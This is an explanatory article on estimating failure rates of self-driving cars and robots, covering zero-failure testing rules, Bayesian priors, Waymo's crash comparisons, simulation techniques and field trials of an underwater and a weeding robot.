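# Combining operational data with prior evidence about learned components in the reliability assessment of self-driving cars and robots

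## How failure rates are estimated and why rare failures are hard to rule out

Reliability assessment estimates how often a system will fail and how much confidence that estimate deserves. For self-driving cars and mobile robots, the most direct evidence comes from operating them on public roads, in the field or in simulation. This evidence matters more for these machines than for older safety-critical systems because much of their software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that most established ways of checking software before use don't work for such software. But the most worrying failures, such as fatal crashes, are rare, so a failure-free record of ordinary length does surprisingly little to rule them out. Bayesian statistics, which starts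 from a stated degree of belief and revises it as data arrive, lets engineers include what they knew before operation began.

### Failure rates and the inputs behind them

A failure rate is the probability of the failure of interest per mile, per mission or per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act. The right unit depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a probability per demand for an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. For flight control they suggest a probability per flight, because the danger is concentrated at take-off and landing. For cars, the rate is usually fatalities or crashes per mile. For a component inside the car, the unit can be much smaller. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data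 Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that allows or overrides a planned manoeuvre, and count each decision as one demand, rather than each camera frame.

A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from machine learning, such as an object detector. Once the model is fixed after training, it produces the same output every time it receives the same input. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image will miss that pedestrian every time it receives that image. So it is not obvious why its failures should be described with a probability.

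The probability comes from the inputs. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, treat the inputs that reach a program in use as random, some more frequent than others, and they call the specification of those inputs and their relative frequencies the operational profile. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes the failure probability of a learned model as a sum over that profile:

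failure probability = Σ (1 if the model is wrong on input x, otherwise 0) × Pr(x)

A classifier's failure rate is its probability of misclassification per input (pmi), which depends on how often it meets different conditions. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10 in heavy rain and 1 in 1,000 in clear weather. In a city where heavy rain accounts for 1% of encounters, it misses about 0.2% of pedestrians overall. Where heavy rain accounts for 20%, the same software misses about 2.1%, roughly ten times as many. A failure rate therefore applies to a system in a particular setting, and a test estimates it only if each kind of case appears about as often in the test as it will in use.

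### How long a clean record has to be

The standard model treats each mile, mission or demand as a separate trial that fails with the same fixed probability x, whatever happened in earlier trials. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli process. One trial passes with probability 1 − x, and because the trials are independent the probabilities multiply, so the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − x)^n

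A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without failing, so a run of that length with no failures is only weak evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

Now suppose the assessor wants to show that the failure rate does not exceed some claimed bound p. If the true rate were p or worse, the chance of a clean run of n trials would be at most (1 − p)^n. The classical approach makes n large enough to push this chance down to 5%, which requires n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, so

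n ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below 1/1,000 takes exactly 2,995 trials without a failure. Medical statisticians use the same result to estimate risk from a fixed number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) tells surgeons that after n operations without a given complication, the 95% upper limit on its risk is 3/n. Reaching 99% confidence takes 4.6/p trials without a failure. A single failure during the test raises the number of trials needed for 95% confidence to about 4.7/p.

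Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one fatality per 100 million miles, so showing that a self-driving car is no worse takes about 300 million fatality-free miles, close to the 275 million in a RAND Corporation study. Fleets can now cover such distances. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 271 million driverless miles for the robotaxi company Waymo. But the calculation assumes an unchanged system with no fatalities, and makers typically update their vehicles as the miles accumulate. Some makers also aim for a fatality rate far below the human average. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻¹⁰ per mile would take 30 billion fatality-free miles.

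The rates of more common events are much easier to estimate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. That is about 64 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 25% without any prior knowledge.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test an aircraft computer against a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. That requirement implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A single test unit would run for over a million years on average before failing even once, and 10,000 units running in parallel would still need 114 years to produce one failure.

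Zhao and colleagues consider the independent-trials model an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. Salako and Muhammad are more cautious, because consecutive decisions in the same stretch of traffic resemble one another. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, think a single overall failure probability rarely suits learned components, because their performance varies so much with conditions. The model is still the natural starting point, but even when all its assumptions hold, rare failures are hard to rule out.

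### Two meanings of "95% confident"

The 3/p rule gives classical confidence, meaning that if the failure rate exceeded p, a failure-free record this long would occur at most 5% of the time. People often misread this as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below p, but classical statistics treats the failure rate as a fixed unknown number and assigns it no probability.

Bayesian statistics does assign one. The assessor begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the operational data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible rate. For k failures in n trials it is proportional to x^k (1 − x)^(n−k), which reduces to (1 − x)^n for a clean record. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

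posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The posterior is the probability distribution over failure rates given the observed data. Bayesian confidence in a bound p is the posterior probability that the failure rate is at most p.

Take a delivery robot that, for simplicity, can have only one of two failure rates: 1 in 10,000 missions if the developers did their job well, or 1 in 100 if they missed something. The robot completes 300 missions without failure. The chance of this is 0.970 for the good robot and 0.049 for the bad one. An assessor who started at 50:50 now gives the good robot 0.970 / (0.970 + 0.049), or 95%. Other starting points lead elsewhere:

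| Prior probability of the good robot | After 100 clean missions | After 300 clean missions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 69% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.4% |

Three hundred missions is the number the 3/p rule requires for a bound of 1 in 100, so the classical assessor reports 95% confidence in every row. The Bayesian assessor's confidence ranges from 69% to 99.4%, depending on what was known beforehand. Evidence from before operation can therefore replace some testing, but a sceptical prior can increase the amount of testing required.

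### Why the prior dominates when nothing has failed

In the robot example, the two candidate rates differed by a factor of 100 and the test was long enough to tell them apart. This is harder for road safety. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini imagines a car that has driven a million miles without a fatality and whose true rate is either one death per 100 million miles or one per 10 million. The chance of the clean record is 0.990 at the lower rate and 0.905 at the higher one. The record is therefore only 1.09 times as likely at the lower rate, so it barely changes the assessor's odds between the two rates, whatever those odds were before the drive.

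When a system completes n trials without a failure, the likelihood of a failure rate x is (1 − x)^n, which is close to 1 for every rate well below 1/n. The test therefore rules out high failure rates but leaves the low ones in the same proportions as in the prior. Any conclusion about those low rates comes mostly from the prior.

Priors meant to be neutral can give very different results when no failures have been observed. One common choice is the uniform distribution, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses it to estimate the failure rate after n demands without failure as 1/(n + 2), so 1,000 demands without failure give about 1 in 1,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior matters, using the example of a new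 medical contrast agent given to 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. The uniform prior puts the 95% upper limit on the risk at 1.8%, almost the same as the 3/n rule, but other priors that statisticians also regard as uninformative can put it arbitrarily close to zero. The uniform prior is also implausible here because, before any data, it gives even odds that more than half of all patients will have a serious reaction.

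They then build a prior from what doctors knew about the old agent, which caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients. They centre the prior on that rate and put 95% of its probability below 0.75%. This prior carries about as much information as data from 28 patients. After the same 167 cases without a reaction, the 95% limit falls to 0.11%, a sixteenth of the limit under the uniform prior.

Winkler and colleagues conclude from this that analysts should openly state all available knowledge in a full prior and report the full posterior. Zhao and colleagues see the same sensitivity as a danger. An engineer may have grounds for saying "80% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000" but none for the rest of the curve that a full prior requires. If the engineer invents the rest and the data contain no failures, the invented parts can strongly affect the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose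 conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which uses only the part of the prior that the engineer can defend and reports the worst conclusion consistent with it. This caution seems right for safety claims, at least when nobody can check the full curve against experience in the way doctors could for the old contrast agent.

### Littlewood and Strigini on the limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini set out the general problem in 1993, prompted by requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. They worked in hours instead of trials. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor brings essentially no prior knowledge, represented by a flat prior over the failure rate. Then the probability that it survives a further t hours is

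t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t = t₀ gives a probability of one half, so a record of t₀ hours without failure supports an even chance of another t₀ hours without failure. An assessor who wants even odds that a system will survive 10⁹ hours must therefore first observe 10⁹ hours without failure.

They also calculated how strong a prior would have to be to meet the requirement after so short a test. In this example, the program must have an even chance of running 10⁶ hours without failure, but the test lasts only 10³ hours. Under one prior that meets the requirement, the assessor already gave the program a 45.8% chance of lasting 10⁶ hours before the test, and 10³ hours without failure raised that to 50%. The other priors they tried were no better, so the assessor had to hold most of that belief before testing began.

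Littlewood and Strigini examined possible sources of such a belief and found each of them weak. If we start from ignorance, a development method that has succeeded in all n earlier projects has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, which is only 92% after ten successes. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the product, which may not match the world. Calculating the reliability of a system from that of its parts works well for hardware, but software parts tend to fail together, since an input that is hard for one version of a program is often hard for another. Any attempt to infer a vehicle's reliability from that of its learned components has to deal with this problem. Combining the sources by Bayes' rule gave more confidence than any one of them alone, but not dramatically more. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method existed for validating such extreme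 reliability in complex software, and recommended designs that do not depend on it, with simple, separate safety mechanisms.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on the reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it. They reject the fixed numerical limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, that later writers often attributed to them. They thought their basic message still held after 20 years, although cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt about such tests is whether the simulator and the procedure that decides whether each answer was correct can be trusted, rather than whether the record is long enough.

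### The gap between components and whole systems

Tests of the learned components seem an obvious source of this prior knowledge, since engineers can run a detector on a large set of labelled images without putting a vehicle on the road. But Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, found that statistical studies of whole self-driving cars, underwater vehicles and weeding robots usually treated the machine as a closed box, counting its failures and ignoring what was known about its components. Some of the same researchers had earlier provided a Bayesian method for including such knowledge, but had not discussed where to obtain it.

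Component testing rarely led to a claim about the vehicle. Pai notes that the link between a system's safety target and the accuracy scores of a model inside it is often unclear. One reason is that a wrong answer from the component does not necessarily cause the system to fail. He gives the example of an aircraft braking aid that looks for "no entry" signs on the airfield. The component checks 12 images in succession and confirms a sign once it has detected one in enough of them, so a single missed image may do no harm. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) points out that, conversely, a component can meet its specification and still contribute to an unsafe state through its interaction with other parts, for example when a planner maintains speed even though the detector has reported low confidence.

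Industry mostly accepts this gap. According to Herd and colleagues, current safety cases combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest, and complete statistical evidence for an entire system is typically neither available nor required. Their method estimates the reliability of one learned component at a time, and they leave combining several components to future work.

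## Road and simulation records of self-driving cars

### How many miles each claim needs

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles before their record could support a claim about deaths. They took the human benchmark from US statistics for 2013, which show 32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

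That is the best case, because a real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock therefore worked out two harder claims as well, and repeated all three for injuries and crashes:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
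| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, for a car that is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the number of events. An estimate based on k failures has a relative error of about 1.96/√k, so an error of 20% takes 96 deaths, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. For the third row, let h be the human rate and λ the car's true rate. The distance is

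n = λ × ((1.645 + z) / (h − λ))²

where 1.645 sets the 95% confidence and z sets the chance that the test succeeds if the car really is better. With z = 0 the chance is only 50% and the car needs 5 billion miles. Raising the chance to 80% (z = 0.842) takes the distance to 11 billion. The gap h − λ enters as a square, so small improvements are extremely expensive to prove, and a car that is 5% better would need 215 billion miles.

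These are minimum distances because Kalra and Paddock treat the death rate for human drivers as exactly known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

A much safer car would need far fewer test miles than the one in the 20% example. The formula uses an approximation that needs about 30 failures or more, so it doesn't work for large improvements, but an exact calculation with the Poisson distribution does. If a car causes 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, driving it about 580 million miles gives a better than 80% chance of showing that its death rate is below theirs. This is about a twentieth of the 11 billion miles needed in the 20% example.

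### What 271 million driverless miles show

In its latest comparison with human drivers, published in September, Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million miles six months earlier, so the fleet now covers about 200 million miles a year. At that pace it would reach 5 billion miles in a little over 20 years, compared with 225 years for Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet.

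Waymo gives the reduction for each kind of crash, together with the number of crashes avoided, and from these two figures one can recover the counts. The intervals below follow from the counts by the exact Poisson method and treat the human benchmark as correct:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers over the same miles | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
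| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance can't explain differences of this size. The more important doubt is whether the benchmark is fair. Waymo builds it from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the company operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Location matters a great deal, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix one.

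Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and the human drivers it is compared with. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it should.

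Waymo also assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes, and raises the benchmark to account for them. This is the most questionable adjustment, because the 32% is a national estimate and the true share may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate drops from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still about 74% lower, rather than 82%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries don't include this correction.

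Two other features of the service could bias the comparison, in opposite directions. The Waymo study *do time of day and day of week matter* found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. The main benchmark does not adjust for time of day, so it understates robotaxis' advantage if they drive more at night than other cars do. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. This could overstate the advantage, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Waymo responds that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. That seems a good answer for injuries in general, but it is weaker for serious injuries, where the comparison is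 based on three events.

### Independent and peer-reviewed comparisons

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that operators must file with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22% of 736 crashes on public roads met this standard. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of those crashes between 2021 and 2024, which gives the rate of 1.28 per million miles cited earlier. This is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the figures that Smart Cities Dive reports. The count of 64 implies a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction.

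The classification involves judgement, but the two rates would be equal only if the coders had wrongly dismissed about 140 Waymo crashes. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost identical to Waymo's own figure. The study is not fully independent because Waymo supplied the driverless mileage.

The results for single cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures measure different outcomes, and Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which probably have higher human crash rates than the region as a whole. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human rate, but from a small sample. The evidence that robotaxis are safer in a single city is therefore much weaker than the overall totals suggest.

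Earlier studies over shorter distances found similar reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and finds significant reductions in crashes with injuries, airbag deployments or serious injuries. It is the newest of the peer-reviewed comparisons on which Waymo bases its method. Insurance data avoid the problem of crashes not reported to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over about 25 million miles. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

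All of this concerns one company. Other operators must report their crashes but not their miles, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all operators, which does not require mileage but does not measure how often their cars crash.

### Which claims the mileage supports

Waymo's 271 million miles are ample for comparing its cars with human drivers on injuries of any severity and on airbag crashes. Its serious-injury rate is clearly lower than the human rate, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 15% of it. More miles won't help much with the most minor collisions, because the human data on them are poor. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reports, both vehicles changed speed by less than 1 mile per hour, and no comparable record exists for human drivers.

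Waymo's 271 million miles are still too few to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than the RAND rate for human drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of 95% confidence, and with one death it would need about 435 million miles. Waymo itself says that it has too few miles for a significant result, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries. The RAND rate is also a poor benchmark for this fleet, because it covers the whole country and includes motorcycles, trucks and freeways.

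An 82% fall in injury crashes implies an equal fall in deaths only if the proportion of injury crashes that are fatal stays the same, and Waymo's mix of crashes differs from that of human drivers. Front-to-rear collisions make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark, because they fell by only about half while crashes at intersections fell by 96%. Waymo's mix looks milder so far, with 1.6% of injury crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 5.7% for humans, but three serious crashes are too few to establish what share is fatal.

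The totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each part, and researchers have long pooled different makes and models when studying safety features such as automatic braking. But the crash rate has probably not been constant. Waymo's earlier calculation included 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. That leaves about 46 for the following 200 million, so the rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles. Changes in the mix of cities or in the counting rules may explain part of the drop. If the rest is real improvement, the pooled rate overstates the current software's crash rate, though it can't guarantee anything about the next release. Waymo relies on a separate review to assess each release beforehand, then uses the road record to check whether the review works.

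### Disengagements and reliability growth

Engineers have long had statistical models for software that changes while they test it. A reliability-growth model assumes that each failure exposes a fault, which the developers try to fix, so the gaps between failures tend to lengthen. Engineers fit the model to past gaps and use it to predict the next one. This requires many failures, so for cars it works only with a common event such as a disengagement, in which control passes from the automated system to a human driver.

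*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied eight such models to 51 months of Waymo's tests in California, which included 528 disengagements. The state publishes only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points in that month's miles, and repeated this to check that the results did not depend on the placement. After every disengagement, each model predicted the median distance to the next.

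The models disagreed, and most turned out to be consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues judged each model by how well it had predicted so far, because the plausibility of a model's assumptions has been a poor guide in the past. If a model is well calibrated, half of the actual gaps should be shorter than its predicted median, a tenth should be shorter than its 10% point (the distance it gave the gap a 10% probability of falling below), and so on. Where a model had missed in a regular way, they corrected its later predictions by the same amount. For example, if 20% of the gaps had fallen below the model's 10% point, they treated the 10% point in its later predictions as the 20% point.

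This brought the models much closer together. Zhao and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the models had assigned to the observed gaps between disengagements. After about the 400th disengagement, the most optimistic of the five models shown did worse than the other four. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

A test manager can use such a forecast to plan how many miles and safety drivers the next phase needs. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting it as evidence of safety.

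The number of disengagements depends on the human driver as well as the car. As the car improves, the driver may trust it more, pay less attention and become less able to take over. Suppose that a car makes 10 dangerous errors per 100,000 miles and the driver catches 9 of them. An update halves the errors to 5, but the driver has become less attentive and catches only 3. Disengagements have fallen by two-thirds, while the errors that nobody catches have doubled from 1 to 2. Treating disengagements as a safety score would also give companies a reason to reduce disengagements without making the car safer.

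The other reason, which applies even to a perfect measure, is that safety depends on the version now on the road, and the latest update may have departed from the earlier trend. If the update made the car much less safe, the model's estimates would not reflect this until the next failure. Disengagements happen every few thousand miles, so a bad update soon shows up in them. Deaths can take much longer to reveal one. If an update raised the death rate from one in 500 million miles to one in 50 million, the fleet would still drive 50 million miles on average before the first death. For claims about rare failures, Zhao and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference. They suggest that growth models may help to supply a prior for the current version, at least where the required failure rate is not extremely low.

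### What simulated miles add

Simulation can test a new version before anyone is exposed to it, and can present situations that the fleet has rarely encountered. Kalra and Paddock list it as one method that could supplement road testing, but they expect some uncertainty to remain.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This method addresses deaths directly, which the road record can't yet do. But the sample contains only crashes that humans had, so these results show how many human deaths the system might prevent. They don't measure the system's own death rate, which also includes deaths from any crashes it has in situations that a human would handle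 easily.

To estimate a failure rate, engineers have to simulate ordinary driving as well, with each situation appearing as often as it does on the road. Uneventful miles take up most of the computing time. For a fixed learned component, a thousand identical replays of one scene count as only one trial.

Importance sampling is the standard way to get more from each run. The engineers choose dangerous situations far more often than they occur in traffic, then weight each result to undo the exaggeration. If situation x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, the estimate from N runs is

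failure rate ≈ (1/N) × Σ (1 if run i fails, otherwise 0) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose a car meets a very abrupt cut-in once in 10,000 encounters with other vehicles, crashes in 1% of these cut-ins, and never crashes otherwise. Its crash rate is then one per million encounters. Ordinary simulation needs about 96 million encounters to produce the 96 crashes required to estimate this rate within 20%. If half of the simulated encounters are abrupt cut-ins, one in 200 ends in a crash, so about 19,200 encounters are enough. Each crash is then weighted by 1/5,000, because abrupt cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road.

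Another technique, called splitting, breaks the rare event into stages. Engineers might first simulate until some runs bring two cars within 10 metres, then start new runs from those points until some come within 5 metres, and continue until some end in a collision. If there are six stages and one run in ten passes each, the collision probability is one in a million. About 5,000 runs per stage, or 30,000 in all, estimate this probability with an error of about 20% if the runs are close to independent. The method needs a good measure of how close a run is to failure. Distance works for a cut-in, but it is less useful for a detector that suddenly fails to see a pedestrian.

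Both techniques depend on the engineers knowing roughly which situations are dangerous. Suppose that the car in the cut-in example also crashes once in every 100,000 ordinary encounters, for a reason nobody has thought of. Only 9,600 of the 19,200 runs are ordinary encounters, so there is a 91% chance that none reveals the problem. The engineers would then report one crash per million encounters, with an apparent error of 20%, when the true rate is eleven times as high. Including a large share of ordinary driving in the test protects against this but gives up most of the speed-up.

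### When simulated miles count as operational evidence

Before an assessor adds simulated miles to the n of the 3/p rule, the developer has to show that they are equivalent to real ones. The first step is to show that the simulation assumes the right frequency for each situation. In the cut-in example, if abrupt cut-ins happen three times as often as the engineers assumed, the real crash rate is three times the estimate, however many runs they make. These frequencies have to come from road data, which are scarcest for the rarest situations.

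The simulated world also has to affect the car as the real one would. Rendered pedestrians may be easier or harder for a detector to recognise than real ones, and in a simple replay of recorded traffic the other drivers don't react when the car does something new. Some tests skip the cameras and pass the correct positions of all objects straight to the planning software. Those miles may provide good evidence about planning but provide none about the detector. Littlewood and Strigini noted that long simulated tests also need a trustworthy procedure for deciding whether each run succeeded.

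A developer could check a simulator by simulating the 271 million miles the fleet has already driven, without tuning the simulator to the results, and comparing the predicted and real counts for each crash type. This would provide strong evidence for common events but weaker evidence for rare ones, where simulation is most needed. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, a count compatible with a true average from 8 to 25, so even a perfect match would confirm the simulator only to within a factor of nearly two. The three serious crashes are compatible with averages from 0.6 to 8.8, and there is almost no data on deaths to compare.

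Simulated miles also provide no evidence about hazards that the simulator leaves out. If a missing hazard would kill one person per 200 million miles, the real death rate is at least that high, even after billions of simulated miles without a death. An assessor who counted those miles as road miles would become more and more certain that the rate was lower. Zhao and colleagues instead treat simulation as one possible source of prior confidence, before the car goes on the road, that it has met its engineering goal.

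## Field and simulation trials of underwater and agricultural robots

Underwater and agricultural robots have much shorter records than self-driving cars. A published trial usually covers a few hours or days of operation. But their reliability targets are also lower, because most failures end a mission or damage some plants. If an operator can accept one failed mission in 100, the 3/p rule requires only 300 missions without a failure. Their varied surroundings are a bigger difficulty. A corn field in flower looks very different to a camera than the same field after harvest, so 300 missions in one may be weak evidence about the other.

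Many of these trials also differed from the road comparisons in that engineers ran them to find faults rather than to estimate a failure rate. Engineers looking for faults choose difficult conditions, vary them widely and repair what they find. To estimate a failure rate, they need each condition to occur as often in the test as in use, a fixed definition of failure and a robot that doesn't change during the trial. The share of failed runs in a fault-finding trial depends on how difficult the engineers made the test, so it isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use.

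### An underwater robot in the Mayotte lagoon

In *Testing an Underwater Robot Executing Transect Missions in Mayotte*, Hereau, Godary-Dejean and colleagues (2020) tested a prototype robot that films fish and their habitats for marine biologists. On each mission, called a transect, the robot dives, finds its position, travels to a start point and follows a straight line while recording. It steers itself, but a 200-metre cable connects it to a boat, where an operator can take over. Its navigation used conventional estimation and control software, so the results concern a whole robot rather than a learned component.

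The team ran 108 transects over eight days in early 2019, at several sites and at target depths from 2 to 40 metres. They then checked the logs against 20 properties. For example, the robot had to stay within 3 metres of the line, keep at least 0.75 metres above the seabed and never lose contact with the boat for more than 3 seconds. The logs lacked data for four properties, including water leaks and battery voltage.

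Hereau and colleagues give each violation rate as a share of the runs in which they could check that property. From these rates one can recover how many transects got through each stage:

| Stage | Transects | Share of all 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 108 | 100% |
| Found its position after diving | 99 | 92% |
| Reached the start point | 48 | 44% |
| Reached the end point | 36 | 33% |
| Filmed at least 70% of the planned volume | 20 | 19% |

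The success rate is 33% if success means reaching the end of the line, and 19% if it means bringing back the video the biologists wanted. Of the 36 transects that reached the end, 56% produced enough video. The failure rate from such a trial therefore depends on what counts as a mission and what counts as a failure.

The trial worked well for finding faults. The acoustic positioning system was far too imprecise. In one transect, two measurements taken 10 seconds apart differed by 19 metres, although the robot had moved only about 3 metres. In 40 runs the robot lost contact with the boat. Hereau and colleagues traced this to a resettable fuse that cut the power, causing the communication software to fail and not recover when the power returned. The robot then couldn't reach the start point, so this fault may explain up to 40 of the 60 runs that never got there.

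The trial is a poor basis for estimating a failure rate because a shared fault caused many of the failures, and repairing it would change the rate for every later run. Of the 108 runs, 67% didn't reach the end of the transect. The 95% interval for that rate would be about 57% to 75% if the runs had been independent.

The checks were also uncertain, because most of them relied on the robot's own estimate of its position. A robot that misjudged its position could pass a check while far from the line. The team laid a rope along the seabed and compared video of the robot with its estimates, which could reveal some large errors but not small ones.

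In 2020 the team tested an improved version that could detect faults and react to them. Hereau, Godary-Dejean and colleagues (2021), in *A Fault Tolerant Control Architecture Based on Fault Trees*, provoked some faults deliberately and simulated others. In one run they pulled the cable to drag the robot off its line. Once it had been more than a metre away for 10 seconds, it stopped the mission and floated towards the surface. If at most one fault occurs per mission, the chance that a fault ends the mission is

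Σ Pr(fault i occurs) × Pr(the robot does not recover from fault i)

Provoking a fault provides evidence about the second factor only. The first still has to come from ordinary missions.

### A weeding robot in virtual fields

Oz is a 120-kilogram robot that weeds between rows of vegetables. It follows the rows with a laser scanner and uses cameras to find the red stakes that mark the end of each row, where it makes a U-turn. Its maker, the French company Naïo Technologies, usually ran a single simulated mission before taking new software into the field. *The virtual lands of Oz* (Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2020) investigated how much more a large set of simulated missions could reveal.

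A program generated the fields in two steps. It first drew random values for 15 parameters, such as the number of rows, the spacing between them, plant density and ground roughness. It followed rules that excluded impossible combinations; for example, a field with four rows must have exactly three spacings. The program then turned these values into a three-dimensional field. It shaped the ground with random noise, placed the plants slightly out of line and left a few out. Oz's real navigation software drove a simulated robot through the field.

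The researchers wrote automatic checks of the recorded data because nobody could watch hundreds of missions. A mission failed if the robot hit a plant or stake, left the field, weeded the rows in the wrong order, used the wrong number of manoeuvres in a U-turn or kept moving after reporting an error. They switched off a speed check after noticing that the simulation's simplified physics made the robot go too fast downhill.

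The 400 runs, five in each of 80 fields, took about 24 hours, and 192 of them (48%) failed. Collisions occurred in 142 runs, and three-quarters of the failed runs had a problem related to a U-turn.

The repeats were necessary because the same software could pass and fail in the same field. This happened in 23 of the 80 fields, while 32 fields produced no failures and 25 produced a failure every time. But repeats of one field still resemble each other, so they add less information than new fields would. The spread between fields gives the 48% a standard error of 0.05, and the number of independent runs with the same standard error is

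0.48 × 0.52 / 0.05² ≈ 100

The 400 runs therefore gave about as much information as 100 independent runs, so the 95% interval is 38% to 58%. If all 400 had been independent, it would be 43% to 53%.

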